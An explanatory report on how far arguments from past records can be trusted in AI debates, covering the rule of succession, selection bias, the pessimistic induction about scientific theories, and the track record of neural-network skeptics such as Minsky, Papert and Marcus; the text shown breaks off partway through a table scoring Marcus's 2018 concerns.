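# How reliable are track-record arguments from the history of science in AI debates?

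## What is a track-record argument, and how much can one prove?

A track-record argument uses how a kind of claim, method or forecaster fared in the past to judge how the present one will fare. Most such arguments are everyday and harmless, as when a patient prefers the surgeon who has done the operation four hundred times, or a bank asks whether an applicant repaid the last loan. They carry more weight than usual in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because the events in dispute, such as the building of a machine that does all human work or the disaster that some people expect from it, have not happened yet. People therefore argue from some seventy years of claims about AI and a much longer history of claims about technology in general.

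*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the main disputes about AI's future are more about the history of technological change than about the machines. People who expect AI to transform society tend to draw exponential curves through the past, while many who doubt it draw S-curves, which climb and then flatten. Both kinds of curve have misled forecasters. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams applied the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology in general. He later extended it to thought, and expected the curve of progress to become vertical by 2025 or sooner. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he called the forecast notional. The American figure is now near 92%. Using either example to dismiss a whole camp would itself be a track-record argument based on a single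 case.

*Deep learning* is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, and today's leading AI systems use it. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Programmers supply examples rather than write the rules for turning an input into an output, and a training procedure makes small changes to the connection strengths (the network's parameters) until the outputs improve. *Scaling* means improving an AI system with more computation, data and model size rather than with a new design. For example, *The history of AI* (Mucci, Finio and Downie, 2024) describes the 2020 launch of OpenAI's GPT-3 as a landmark because of the model's size, 175 billion parameters, with which it could perform many language tasks without extensive extra training for each. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems.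 In this report, a *skeptic* is someone who says that an AI method cannot do something or will soon stop improving.

The common arguments from history in AI debates run roughly as follows. Neural networks have repeatedly done things that skeptics said they never would, so today's skeptics are probably wrong too. Scaling has beaten clever design again and again, so it will continue to do so. AI researchers have promised human-level machines within a generation since the 1950s, so their current predictions deserve little trust. Eminent experts have called inventions impossible shortly before somebody built them, so an expert's claim that something is impossible is weak evidence. Many technologies that alarmed people turned out fine, so the alarm over AI is probably false too.

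### The parts of the argument

These arguments support different conclusions, but they share four parts. The *reference class* is the set of past cases to which the present case is said to belong. The sample consists of the cases from that class that the arguer has in hand. The outcome divides the cases into two groups according to how they turned out. The fourth part is the present case.

In the argument about skeptics, the reference class is every claim that neural networks cannot do some task. The sample might be the dozen such claims that the speaker remembers, and the outcome is whether a network later did the task. The present case might be a new claim that language models will never run a company. The speaker uses the dozen to estimate the *base rate*, which is the share of cases in the reference class that turned out a given way, and then applies that rate to the new claim. The speaker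 therefore makes two inferences, from the sample to the class and from the class to the present case, and either can fail even if the other is sound.

Whether a past claim turned out to be wrong can depend on how we read it. Suppose a skeptic said in 1990 that neural networks could not transcribe ordinary speech on any computer then in existence, and a network did it two decades later on hardware thousands of times faster. The claim counts as an error if we ignore the clause about computers and as correct if we keep it. Someone who makes these decisions case by case, after seeing how each one came out, can change the base rate a lot without saying anything false.

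Track-record arguments are still a respectable form of argument. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman considers how a novice who cannot follow the technical argument might choose between two disagreeing experts. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence the novice might use, including credentials, signs of bias and the number of other experts on each side, and suggests that past track records may be the best of them. Novices can check a record in a field they don't understand, Goldman argues, because some claims that they cannot assess when an expert makes them become easy for anyone to check later. For example, almost nobody today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown real ability, and an onlooker can recognize it without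 knowing any astronomy.

Old claims about AI can often be checked in the same way, which is part of their appeal. But Goldman also acknowledges that novices only occasionally have access to the records they need. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. People in AI debates are usually in a similar position, except that the advocates give them the records.

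### Turing on what people had seen of machines

This kind of argument is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers, and in the same paper considered objections to the idea of thinking machines. One group of objections had the form "you will never be able to make one to do X." Turing listed many examples of X, including being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

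Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these claims, and he guessed that the claims came from experience. A person has seen thousands of machines in a lifetime, each of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose, and useless for any slightly different one. Naturally the person concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing called this "scientific induction" and thought it was largely unconscious, like a burnt child avoiding fire.

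Turing saw two problems with this reasoning. First, he wrote, human works and customs are poor material for induction unless one surveys a very large stretch of space and time. Otherwise one reasons like the English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Second, many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage capacity of most machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits had been very rare. The pattern was real, but it depended on a storage limit that engineers were about to raise.

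Turing was not above using the device himself. Earlier in the same paper he brushes aside a theological objection to thinking machines, partly on the ground that theological arguments had often proved unsatisfactory in the past, and his example is the use of Bible verses against Copernicus. That is a track-record argument against skeptics, with a sample of one, and the person who wanted the conclusion picked the one. (Turing had other replies to the objection, so not much hung on it.)

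### Ten cases, or two

How far should a clean record move anyone? The classic answer is the *rule of succession*, a formula that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. Suppose that some fraction *p* of all cases turn out a given way, and that we start out so ignorant of *p* that every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely. If we then observe *s* successes in *n* independent trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

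(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The derivation is short for an unbroken record. If the fraction is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p* to the power *n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + 1 successes in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the chance of *n* + 1 successes by the chance of *n* gives the chance of one more success after *n*, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

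If ten skeptics out of ten proved wrong, the rule gives an 11/12 chance, or about 92%, that the eleventh is wrong too. That is a strong result from a small record, provided the ten were separate trials. It partly explains why these arguments are persuasive.

The cases are often not independent. Imagine that five of the ten skeptics had argued that networks of any useful size would take too long to train, and the other five that nobody would ever collect enough examples. The first argument failed when computers got faster, and the second failed when the internet supplied the examples. The ten cases then count as only two independent trials. Two wrong predictions out of two give a 3/4 chance that the next skeptic is wrong, so the chance that the next skeptic is right triples from one in twelve to one in four, even though all ten stories are still true.

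Real cases usually fall somewhere between full independence and mere repetition. Statisticians correct for this with a standard formula. If every pair among *n* cases has correlation *r*, the cases provide about as much information about the underlying average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones would. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5 independent cases, or a little under two. A thousand would still be equivalent to slightly less than two, because the formula never rises above 1/*r*. Adding more examples from the same decade, about the same technology, therefore does little to answer doubts about independence.

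Goldman makes the corresponding point about experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, then once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Even a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time adds nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Their agreement has some value as extra evidence only if they had a chance of catching the guru's mistakes.

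David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general, and objects that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection has some merit. People choose their gurus, and if a follower chose this one after examining many others, that choice gives the novice some evidence about the guru. This rarely applies to historical cases, though. If five skeptics copied one bad argument, its failure is no more informative than if only one skeptic had made it.

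### The cases that people forget

Laplace's rule assumes that successes and failures are equally likely to be included among the cases. But people in a debate usually cite cases from memory, which is selective.

In an example with invented numbers, skeptics make 200 claims over some decades about what AI methods cannot do, and half of the claims prove wrong. People remember half of the wrong claims but only one in twenty of the right ones, because when a claim proves right, the method has failed and there is little to talk about. The remembered record then holds 50 wrong claims and 5 right ones, which makes skeptics appear to have been wrong 91% of the time when the true rate is 50%.

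This is *selection bias*, the distortion that arises when the cases examined are not a fair sample of all cases. *Survivorship bias* is the kind in which failures, or successes, drop out of the record. In a story Cicero tells, a friend showed the philosopher Diagoras temple paintings of sailors who had made vows to the gods and survived storms, and asked whether these did not prove that the gods cared. Diagoras answered that nobody had painted the sailors who drowned.

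The distortion is easy to underestimate. In the table below, the two rates of remembering stay fixed while the true record varies.

| Claims that really proved wrong, out of 200 | Wrong claims remembered | Right claims remembered | Share that looks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (50%) | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 40 (20%) | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| 20 (10%) | 10 | 9 | 53% |

In the bottom row, the skeptics were right nine times out of ten, yet they were wrong in more than half of the claims people remember. A larger sample doesn't correct this. If there were 20,000 claims instead of 200, and half were wrong, people would remember 5,000 wrong claims and 500 right ones. The remembered error rate would still be 91%, and the larger sample would make it look misleadingly precise.

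In this example, one can correct the distortion. A wrong claim is ten times as likely to be remembered as a right one, so the odds in the remembered record are ten times the true odds. Dividing the remembered odds of fifty to five by ten gives the true odds, which are even. But this correction requires knowing the two rates of remembering, and nobody has measured them in the real history of AI. There are signs that they differ. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, a critical essay from before the release of ChatGPT, describes a research community that has told itself the story of its unfair neglect so often that an us-against-them mentality has set in. Such frequent retelling is a sign of a high rate of remembering. The number of times one has heard the story is therefore a poor guide to the base rate, though this does not show that the story is false or that the true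 base rate is anywhere near one half.

The bias can also favour the skeptics, when people remember a funny failed forecast, such as thinking machines by 1980, and forget a dull correct one, such as steady improvement in speech recognition.

### What a list is evidence of

Unlike forgetting, the selection of cases in a debate is usually deliberate. We can judge the selected cases using the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the odds we should assign it after seeing the evidence. A ratio of 100 means the evidence is powerful, while a ratio of 1 means it should not change the odds at all, however vivid it is.

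Suppose a reader is unsure whether nine in ten claims by AI skeptics prove wrong, or only half. Someone then cites ten skeptical claims that all proved wrong.

Suppose someone draws ten skeptical claims at random from a large and complete register of such claims, and all ten turn out to be wrong. This is very strong evidence. If skeptics are wrong 90% of the time, the chance of drawing ten wrong claims in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%. If they are wrong half the time, it is 0.5 to the tenth power, about 0.1%. The result is therefore roughly 357 times as likely at the higher rate, and a reader who gave the two rates even odds should end up more than 99% confident in the higher one.

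Now suppose instead that the person searched for skeptics who were wrong and stopped after finding ten. Among hundreds of claims, at least ten would be wrong on either view. The probability of getting this list is therefore close to 1 on both views, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reader should stay at even odds. The two lists could be identical and still differ as evidence because of how they were compiled, and that information is usually missing from a list.

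*The Bottom Line*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, describes two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A curious inquirer examines the signs on the boxes and then writes a conclusion at the bottom of a page. A clever arguer takes a fee from one box's owner, writes at the bottom of a page that the diamond is in that owner's box, and then fills in reasons above. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have changed it, whereas the arguer's is evidence only of which owner paid more.

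*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, a follow-up by Yudkowsky (2007), gives a sharper version of the puzzle. This arguer can leave things out but can say only true things. For example, the arguer might point out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are in fact more likely to have one. The question is whether each true statement should make the listener a little more confident that the box holds a diamond. If so, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could lead a listener to any conclusion. Advocates in AI debates are mostly in this arguer's position, since their examples are generally real but they chose which ones to present.

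The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is a clear example of the problem. It catalogues dated forecasts about human-level AI, superintelligence and jobs, going back to the 1950s, and sorts them into falsified and still open. As its name suggests, it has no category for forecasts that came true. Every settled forecast in it is therefore a failure, and would be whether AI forecasters as a group had been wrong 95% of the time or 30% of the time. The archive may be very useful for looking up what somebody predicted, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

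Such a list still has a little value as evidence. It refutes the claim that AI forecasters never err, though hardly anyone believes that. Its strength can also be compared with what a motivated search should have turned up. A short entry on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's post appeared, defines *filtered evidence* as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and says that a careful reader can still use it. Commenters on the post disagreed about how. Tom Breton proposed that the listener should start with a low probability and go above one half only when the case is as strong as one would expect from a hired arguer with evenly balanced facts. Yudkowsky replied that the probability starts at one half, rises with each point the arguer makes, and drops sharply when the arguer stops, because stopping reveals that there were no more points to come.

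The two accounts differ on how the listener reasons, but in both the listener ends up comparing the list with the one they would have expected whether or not the claim was true. A thin list can therefore weaken its author's case. If someone with the entire history of technology to search, and every motive to search it, offers only three weak examples, the audience has some reason to think that good examples are scarce.

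The same ratio explains why some records deserve the trust Goldman gives them. Someone guessing at yes-or-no questions will be right half the time. Goldman points out that many experts face questions with a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient, or which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the moon. A guesser would almost never get these right, so each success has a very high likelihood ratio. Two or three correct predictions can outweigh a long string of vague ones if they were bold, specific, dated and made in public by someone whose misses are also on the record.

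### Likeness and cause

Even if a record passes all of these tests, so that the cases are complete, separate and fairly scored, we still have to infer from the class to the present case. The rule of succession applies only if the next trial is of the same kind as the earlier ones, and it can't be used to check whether that is true.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking history to be five thousand years long, he counted 1,826,213 sunrises without a failure and calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds are far better for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons. That person knows why the pattern holds, so they can also say what would end it.

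Other patterns have no known cause behind them, such as one that Pierre de Fermat noticed in the seventeenth century. He studied numbers of the form 2^(2^*k*) + 1, where *k* is 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first five are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, all prime, and Fermat believed that the rest were prime too, though he admitted that he had no proof. After five primes out of five, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/7 that the next number is prime. Leonhard Euler later showed that the next number, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641, and mathematicians have not found a sixth prime in the series.

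Track-record arguments about AI mostly fall between these two. People have some idea why the old patterns held, and they disagree about whether the reasons still apply. The essay on overconfident deep learning technologists is an example. It grants that the field has a history of proving skeptics wrong, but denies that this discredits people who doubt that AI can predict crime or job performance. In its view, deep learning overcame technical obstacles, such as too little data and computing power, while predicting what will happen to a person is a different kind of problem. The essay's subtitle goes further and says that the past doesn't predict the future. That can't be right as stated, and the essay itself later appeals to track record when it reminds readers that products often take five or ten years to get from a working prototype to the mass market. Its better arguments are the claimed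 difference in kind and the finding, which doesn't depend on anyone's track record, that elaborate methods had trouble beating simple statistical ones on social prediction tasks.

So there are four things to ask of any track-record argument about AI, whichever side it favours:

- How did someone choose the cases?
- Are the cases independent of one another?
- Is the present case like them?
- Is there a known cause of the pattern, and does it still operate?

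## What happened when philosophers argued this way about scientific theories?

The track-record argument that philosophers have examined most closely is the *pessimistic induction*, according to which current scientific theories are probably false because successful past theories proved false. It challenges *scientific realism*, the view that well-tested theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Realists rely on the *no-miracles argument*, according to which a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were badly wrong. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives an example of such success in quantum electrodynamics, which predicts the electron's magnetism to better than one part in a billion.

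The argument predates the professional literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces it to Paris in the 1890s, when public intellectuals were announcing the "bankruptcy of science". Leo Tolstoy and the physiologist Charles Richet took opposite sides, and both cited real cases. Tolstoy wrote that later generations would look on some of the century's science as his own looked on scholasticism, because nobody had a right to suppose the century was an exception. Richet replied that in 1823 two researchers had declared it almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood, and that chemists had done it forty years later.

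### Three theories that worked

Larry Laudan gave the argument its best-known form in 1981, when he listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, three of which come up constantly.

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which it releases as it burns. They thought a candle under a jar goes out because air can absorb only so much phlogiston. They explained rusting and breathing the same way, and thought that in smelting, an ore takes up phlogiston from charcoal and becomes a metal. Joseph Priestley correctly predicted that a metal's ash would turn back into metal when heated in what we now call hydrogen.

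According to the caloric theory, heat was a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. Its particles repelled each other, so things expanded when heated. Laplace used the theory to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low, and Sadi Carnot used it to work out the limits of steam engines.

The ether was the medium that light waves were supposed to travel in. Augustin Fresnel's version of the wave theory implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it.

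Chemists now explain burning by oxygen, physicists explain heat by the motion of particles, and light needs no medium. Laudan guessed that for every highly successful past theory whose central entities we still believe in, we could find six whose central entities we don't. If that ratio also holds for current theories, a successful theory has a one-in-seven chance of being true. Laudan didn't explain where the ratio came from, and it depends on what counts as one theory and what counts as success.

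### A list chosen to make a point

Laudan searched for successful theories that had later failed and listed the ones he found. Like any list that someone compiles to support a conclusion, his has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that he could have compiled it about as easily if the conclusion were false. Seungbae Park called this kind of selection the fallacy of biased statistics.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Moti Mizrahi tried to replace the list with a random sample. Mizrahi searched Oxford's dictionaries of chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of modern science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", which returned 1,046 entries, and used a random number generator to pick 40. Mizrahi classed 32 of these as accepted, five as debated, including superstrings and the multiverse, and only three as abandoned (the ether, absolute space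 and epigenesis).

The source of the sample is a problem. A philosopher's blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), raised this objection to an earlier sample of Mizrahi's, in which 15% of theories were abandoned and about 12% more were debated. Most of the reference works were guides to present-day science, which have little reason to describe theories that nobody holds any more. Mizrahi replies that the chemistry and physics dictionaries have entries on phlogiston and caloric. Those entries show that the books include some abandoned theories, but not how many they leave out. If such books list every current theory and one in ten abandoned ones, a sample of 32 current and three abandoned theories represents 32 current and 30 abandoned ones.

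The scoring is also odd in places. The 32 survivors include "energy transfer" and "polar lipid", which are hardly bold theories that might have failed. "Jumping genes" appear among the debated items, though geneticists accepted them decades ago (a correction that would help Mizrahi). Mizrahi also took a random set of search results from physics papers, counted 42 current theoretical entities in them, and noted that this is more than three times as many as the twelve on Laudan's list. That comparison is uninformative because Laudan simply chose to stop at twelve. Random selection kept the author from favoring certain examples, but it couldn't make up for what the dictionaries had left out. The philosopher K. Brad Wray called the earlier sampling preliminary, and that still seems about right.

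### How common were true theories?

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that the pessimistic conclusion wouldn't follow even if a fair sample of past theories confirmed Laudan's six-to-one ratio. Colin Howson had independently made the same point against the no-miracles argument in 2000, and Magnus and Callender combined the two criticisms. They use the example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, about 51 in a thousand will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Most positive results are wrong, even though the test is good, because the disease is rare.

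A theory's success may be like a positive result on the test, and its truth like having the disease. In the invented figures below, every true theory and one in twenty false theories succeed in both periods. Only the share of proposed theories that are true changes.

| | True theories | False theories | False but successful | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 1,200 | 60 | 14% |
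| Present | 400 | 800 | 40 | 91% |

The top row gives exactly Laudan's ratio, sixty failures to ten survivors. Yet someone today who took a theory's success as a sign of its truth would be right ten times in eleven. A realist can therefore accept the whole historical record and explain it by saying that true theories were scarce in the past.

Nobody knows what share of current theories is true, and Magnus and Callender think this defeats both sides' arguments. If we had an independent way to find out, we wouldn't need either argument, and without such a way, neither argument works. Even a perfectly random sample of past theories wouldn't help, they say. They compare taking one to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second.

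Saatsi (2005) replies in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* that the class of false and unsuccessful theories has no boundary. It could include every idea in a journal or only the proposals of eminent scientists. Adding 10,000 forgotten failures to the top row of the table lowers the share of false theories that succeed from 5% to about 0.5%. Success then looks like an excellent test of truth, even though a successful theory is no more likely to be true than before.

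More recent work is more optimistic about base rates. In 2018, Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed starting with how often the theories that scientists test in a field succeed, which people can count. Suppose that 40% succeed, and that false theories succeed at most 5% of the time. Lucky false theories then account for at most five of the 40 percentage points, so at least 35% of the field's theories must be true. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, defends this reasoning against the complaint that a field's past successes are no evidence about a new theory. Nyström argues that we may treat the new theory as a random pick from its field as long as we know nothing relevant that sets it apart, and that anyone who thinks it is different has to name the difference. This is a sensible rule for track records generally. Nyström's defense preserves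 the logic of the no-miracles argument but, as Nyström accepts, doesn't support the 5% figure, which Laudan's cases call into question.

### Where the failures sit

Marc Lange identified a different gap in the argument in 2002, the *turnover fallacy*. Saatsi explains it with a board of ten directors whose membership has changed 240 times in ten years. A new director might expect most of the board to be gone soon, but all 240 changes could have involved one seat, with the other nine directors there the whole time. The board would still have lost 96% of the 250 people who had ever served on it. In the same way, a few unsettled fields could supply most of science's discarded theories. To avoid the fallacy, Lange said, a pessimist must show that at most times in the past, most of the theories scientists then accepted were false. That is much harder to show than a large total of failures.

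Saatsi replies that Laudan wasn't predicting that current theories would be overturned. On this reading, Laudan assumes for the sake of argument that success is a reliable sign of truth. Most of today's successful theories would then be true, and the older theories that contradict them would be false. But many of those older theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. This conclusion would stand even if every current theory happened to be true. Phlogiston, caloric and the ether serve as counterexamples, so they don't need to be a random sample of past theories.

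Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, objects that realists claim only that success usually goes with truth, so a few counterexamples can't refute them, just as a few healthy old smokers can't refute the link between smoking and cancer. This is correct, but realists hadn't counted cases to support their "usually" either. The counterexamples did lead realists to state their view more precisely. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argued that the parts of an old theory that produced its successes tend to survive. For example, Fresnel's equations for reflected light reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Laplace's correction to the speed of sound depended on the fact that air warms when it is compressed quickly, and it didn't much matter whether heat was a fluid.

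Kyle Stanford, a critic of realism, suspects that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, which would guarantee that the two match. Psillos replies that one can examine an old derivation and see which assumptions it needed without knowing what came later. That seems possible for the derivation of the speed of sound, though a historian who already knows the later theories may find it hard to do fairly.

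The failed theories also cluster early in the history of science. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. On that measure, scientists have done at least 95% of all scientific work since 1915 and at least 80% since 1950. Scientists had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a hundred years before Fahrbach wrote, so the whole list comes from roughly the first 5% of scientific work.

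A physicist in 1890, fifteen years before Einstein dispensed with the ether, could not have made quite the same argument. With a doubling time of twenty years, three quarters of all scientific work up to 1890 dated from after 1850, which is about when physicists gave up caloric. Past failures were still fairly recent then, but the failures on Laudan's list no longer are. Fahrbach's argument has other weaknesses. Most articles apply the accepted theory without testing it, so ten times as many articles does not mean ten times as much testing. Young theories have also had less time to fail, a point made in the blog post on Mizrahi. And later lists of false but successful theories include some from after 1915, such as steady-state cosmology, which most astronomers dropped in the 1960s.

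### Suspects and witnesses

Laplace's rule of succession treats each case as a separate trial. Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, points out that rival theories of the same thing are not separate, because at most one of them can be true. If Hercule Poirot clears five suspects, he grows more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Similarly, failed theories are ruled out for good, so as long as the number of plausible candidates is limited, each failure should raise our confidence in those that remain.

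A pessimist can answer that the true theory may not be among the candidates. Ruhmkorff models this with an urn of 100 balls, one of them red for the true theory, and a 10% chance that the red ball leaked out before anyone started drawing. After 50 white balls, the chance that the red one has leaked is 18%. After 99 it is 92%. The last ball then has about an 8% chance of being red, roughly nine times the first ball's chance. So a long run of failures can make the latest theory more likely to be true than its predecessors were, but still probably false. How likely it is to be true depends on the initial chance of a leak, which can't be worked out from the run of failures. Real scientists are worse off, since they don't have a full list of candidates when they begin.

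Stanford's *new induction* concerns the people who make theories. He argues that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of while failing to think of another that their evidence supported just as well. His cases include the theory of heredity, which passed from Charles Darwin's pangenesis through August Weismann's germ plasm to Mendelian genetics. He infers that scientists today are probably missing such alternatives too.

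Mizrahi objects that Stanford chose his eight episodes much as Laudan did, and that somebody had already thought of the alternative when Darwin published pangenesis in 1868, because Gregor Mendel had presented his experiments three years earlier. But hardly anyone noticed Mendel's work until 1900, so it was little use to scientists choosing between theories before then, and the example seems to favour Stanford.

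Ruhmkorff's more fundamental objection is that the episodes may show that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, but they don't show that any particular field today has an alternative to notice.

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, accepts judging a method by its past, as people do when they test a thermometer or decide whether to believe a witness. But he requires the record to *track* the conclusion, which means that the record would have been different if the conclusion were false. For example, a witness's five past lies support the conclusion that the witness is dishonest, because an honest person's statements would have been true.

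Old scientific theories fail the condition. Even if today's theory of heat is true, caloric theory would still have been false, and chemists would still have believed it on the evidence they had. Lipton considers a better version of the argument, in which past failures show that scientists are incompetent and so will keep failing. But science works by proposing theories and rejecting those that fail, so even competent scientists would accumulate many discarded theories. Scientists also now have more data and better instruments, and they know what went wrong before. Lipton concedes that a record with no true theories at all would become suspicious at some point, and nobody can say when.

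Lipton also warns against circular track records. An instrument's past accuracy is no reason to trust it if the only evidence for that accuracy is the instrument's own readings.

### Smaller inductions

Ruhmkorff thinks pessimism has better prospects in a single field with a single method. The example is a 2005 study by John Ioannidis of 45 highly cited medical findings. Later and stronger studies contradicted 16% of them and found effects less than half as large for another 16%. Nobody had properly retested a further 24%. About 41% of the properly retested findings were therefore contradicted or had much smaller effects. One early study seemed to show that hormone therapy protects women from heart disease, but larger trials found that it raised their risk.

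This induction avoids most of the problems with Laudan's. A published finding is easy to count, and citations give a rough measure of how widely people accepted it. The studies all came from 1990 to 2003, when methods changed little. Ioannidis also identified causes of the errors, such as small samples and a lack of random assignment, so a reader can check whether a new study shares them. The scoring still has quirks, such as depending on which result came first. If one study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 10% and a later one finds 65%, the 10% study counts as confirmed, whereas the 65% study would count as refuted if it had come first.

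This argument gives a reader reason to be wary of the first striking study of a treatment, but no new reason to doubt that germs cause disease. Ruhmkorff denies that many such local results could add up to a general distrust of science, because early clinical studies go wrong for different reasons than long-established theories do.

Some objections to Laudan apply only to scientific theories. We need a later theory to conclude that caloric doesn't exist, whereas anyone can see whether a machine did what someone said it never would. But three objections apply to any argument from intellectual history. The cases may be unrepresentative, because someone chose them or the books they came from. A large number of failures may come from one part of the subject where views changed often. And the conditions that produced the record may have changed, which counting more past cases won't show.

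The Paris quarrel over the bankruptcy of science faded in the early twentieth century, after Albert Einstein and Jean Perrin used the jiggling of tiny particles in water to show that atoms exist. Magnus and Callender remark that nobody argued for atoms by claiming that most atomic theories turn out to be true.

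## Were the skeptics of neural networks always wrong?

The best-known recent argument from the skeptics' record comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI before founding an investment firm focused on AI. In a 2024 essay, summarized in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, he argued that "you should never bet against deep learning" because skeptics have said year after year that "deep learning won't be able to do X" and "have been quickly proven wrong."

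Aschenbrenner's evidence covers a decade of one kind of claim, that a network can't do some task. His advice also applies to bets on when a network will do something, how reliably it will do it and whether it will need help from other methods, and skeptics may have a different record on each. He was more careful elsewhere in the essay, warning that developers were running out of internet text for training and might soon hit a serious bottleneck.

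### A proof and a guess

The most famous skeptical work on neural networks long predates the decade Aschenbrenner discusses. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical critique of the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the 1950s to great publicity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls in his Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the *New Yorker* called the perceptron "capable of what amounts to thought."

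Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, with a single layer of adjustable connections, cannot do certain things. Suppose such a network has two inputs, each on or off, and should fire only when exactly one of them is on. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. For it to fire when either input is on alone, each weight must exceed *t*, so the two together exceed 2*t*. For it not to fire when both are off, *t* must be zero or more, so 2*t* is at least *t*. The two weights together therefore exceed *t*, so any training that gets these three cases right also makes the network fire when both inputs are on, which it shouldn't.

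Adding a middle layer easily solves this problem. One unit in that layer fires when at least one input is on, another fires when both are on, and the output fires when the first unit does and the second doesn't. But researchers in 1969 had no good way to train a middle layer, and Minsky and Papert guessed that more complex networks wouldn't achieve much. Their proof still holds, but that guess was wrong.

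Skepticism about neural networks took a long time to turn out wrong. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* cites a 1986 paper in *Nature* that contained almost all of the core technical ideas behind deep learning, but says the data and computers of the 1980s were too limited to show what those ideas could do. The breakthrough came in 2012, when a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton set a record on ImageNet, a large test of object recognition. Someone who bet in 1969 that neural networks would still be poor at recognizing ordinary photographs forty years later would have won. The essay notes that some people think the low interest in neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s was a prudent response to the evidence at the time.

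The guess did some damage in the meantime. According to Nautilus, enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade, and Rosenblatt lost some of his research funding. So the case supports Aschenbrenner's advice only over the long term, and it is a poor example of skeptics being "quickly" proven wrong.

### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus has been testing and criticizing neural networks since the 1990s, so he has left a longer record than most skeptics. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning* listed ten concerns about the method. He traced many of them to a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output the same number he put in. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers. They reproduced some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones. For example, a network given 15 answered 14.

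The network had trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so its last output had never had to switch on. When it received 1111 (15), it returned 1110. A person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy the input, but the network had learned only what the examples required. Marcus concluded that neural networks fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot reliably go beyond them, and he thought the much larger networks of 2018 had the same weakness.

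Here is a rough scoring of the ten concerns as of late 2026.

| Concern in 2018 | Marcus's example or reason | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | People can learn a new word from one definition | Training still takes vast amounts of data, but a trained model can use a new word from one definition |
| Transfers poorly to new situations | A game-playing network failed when the paddle moved | Mostly overturned |
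| Can't handle nested structure | Clauses inside other clauses | Overturned in practice |
| Can't draw open-ended inferences | Working out who is leaving whom | Overturned for everyday text |
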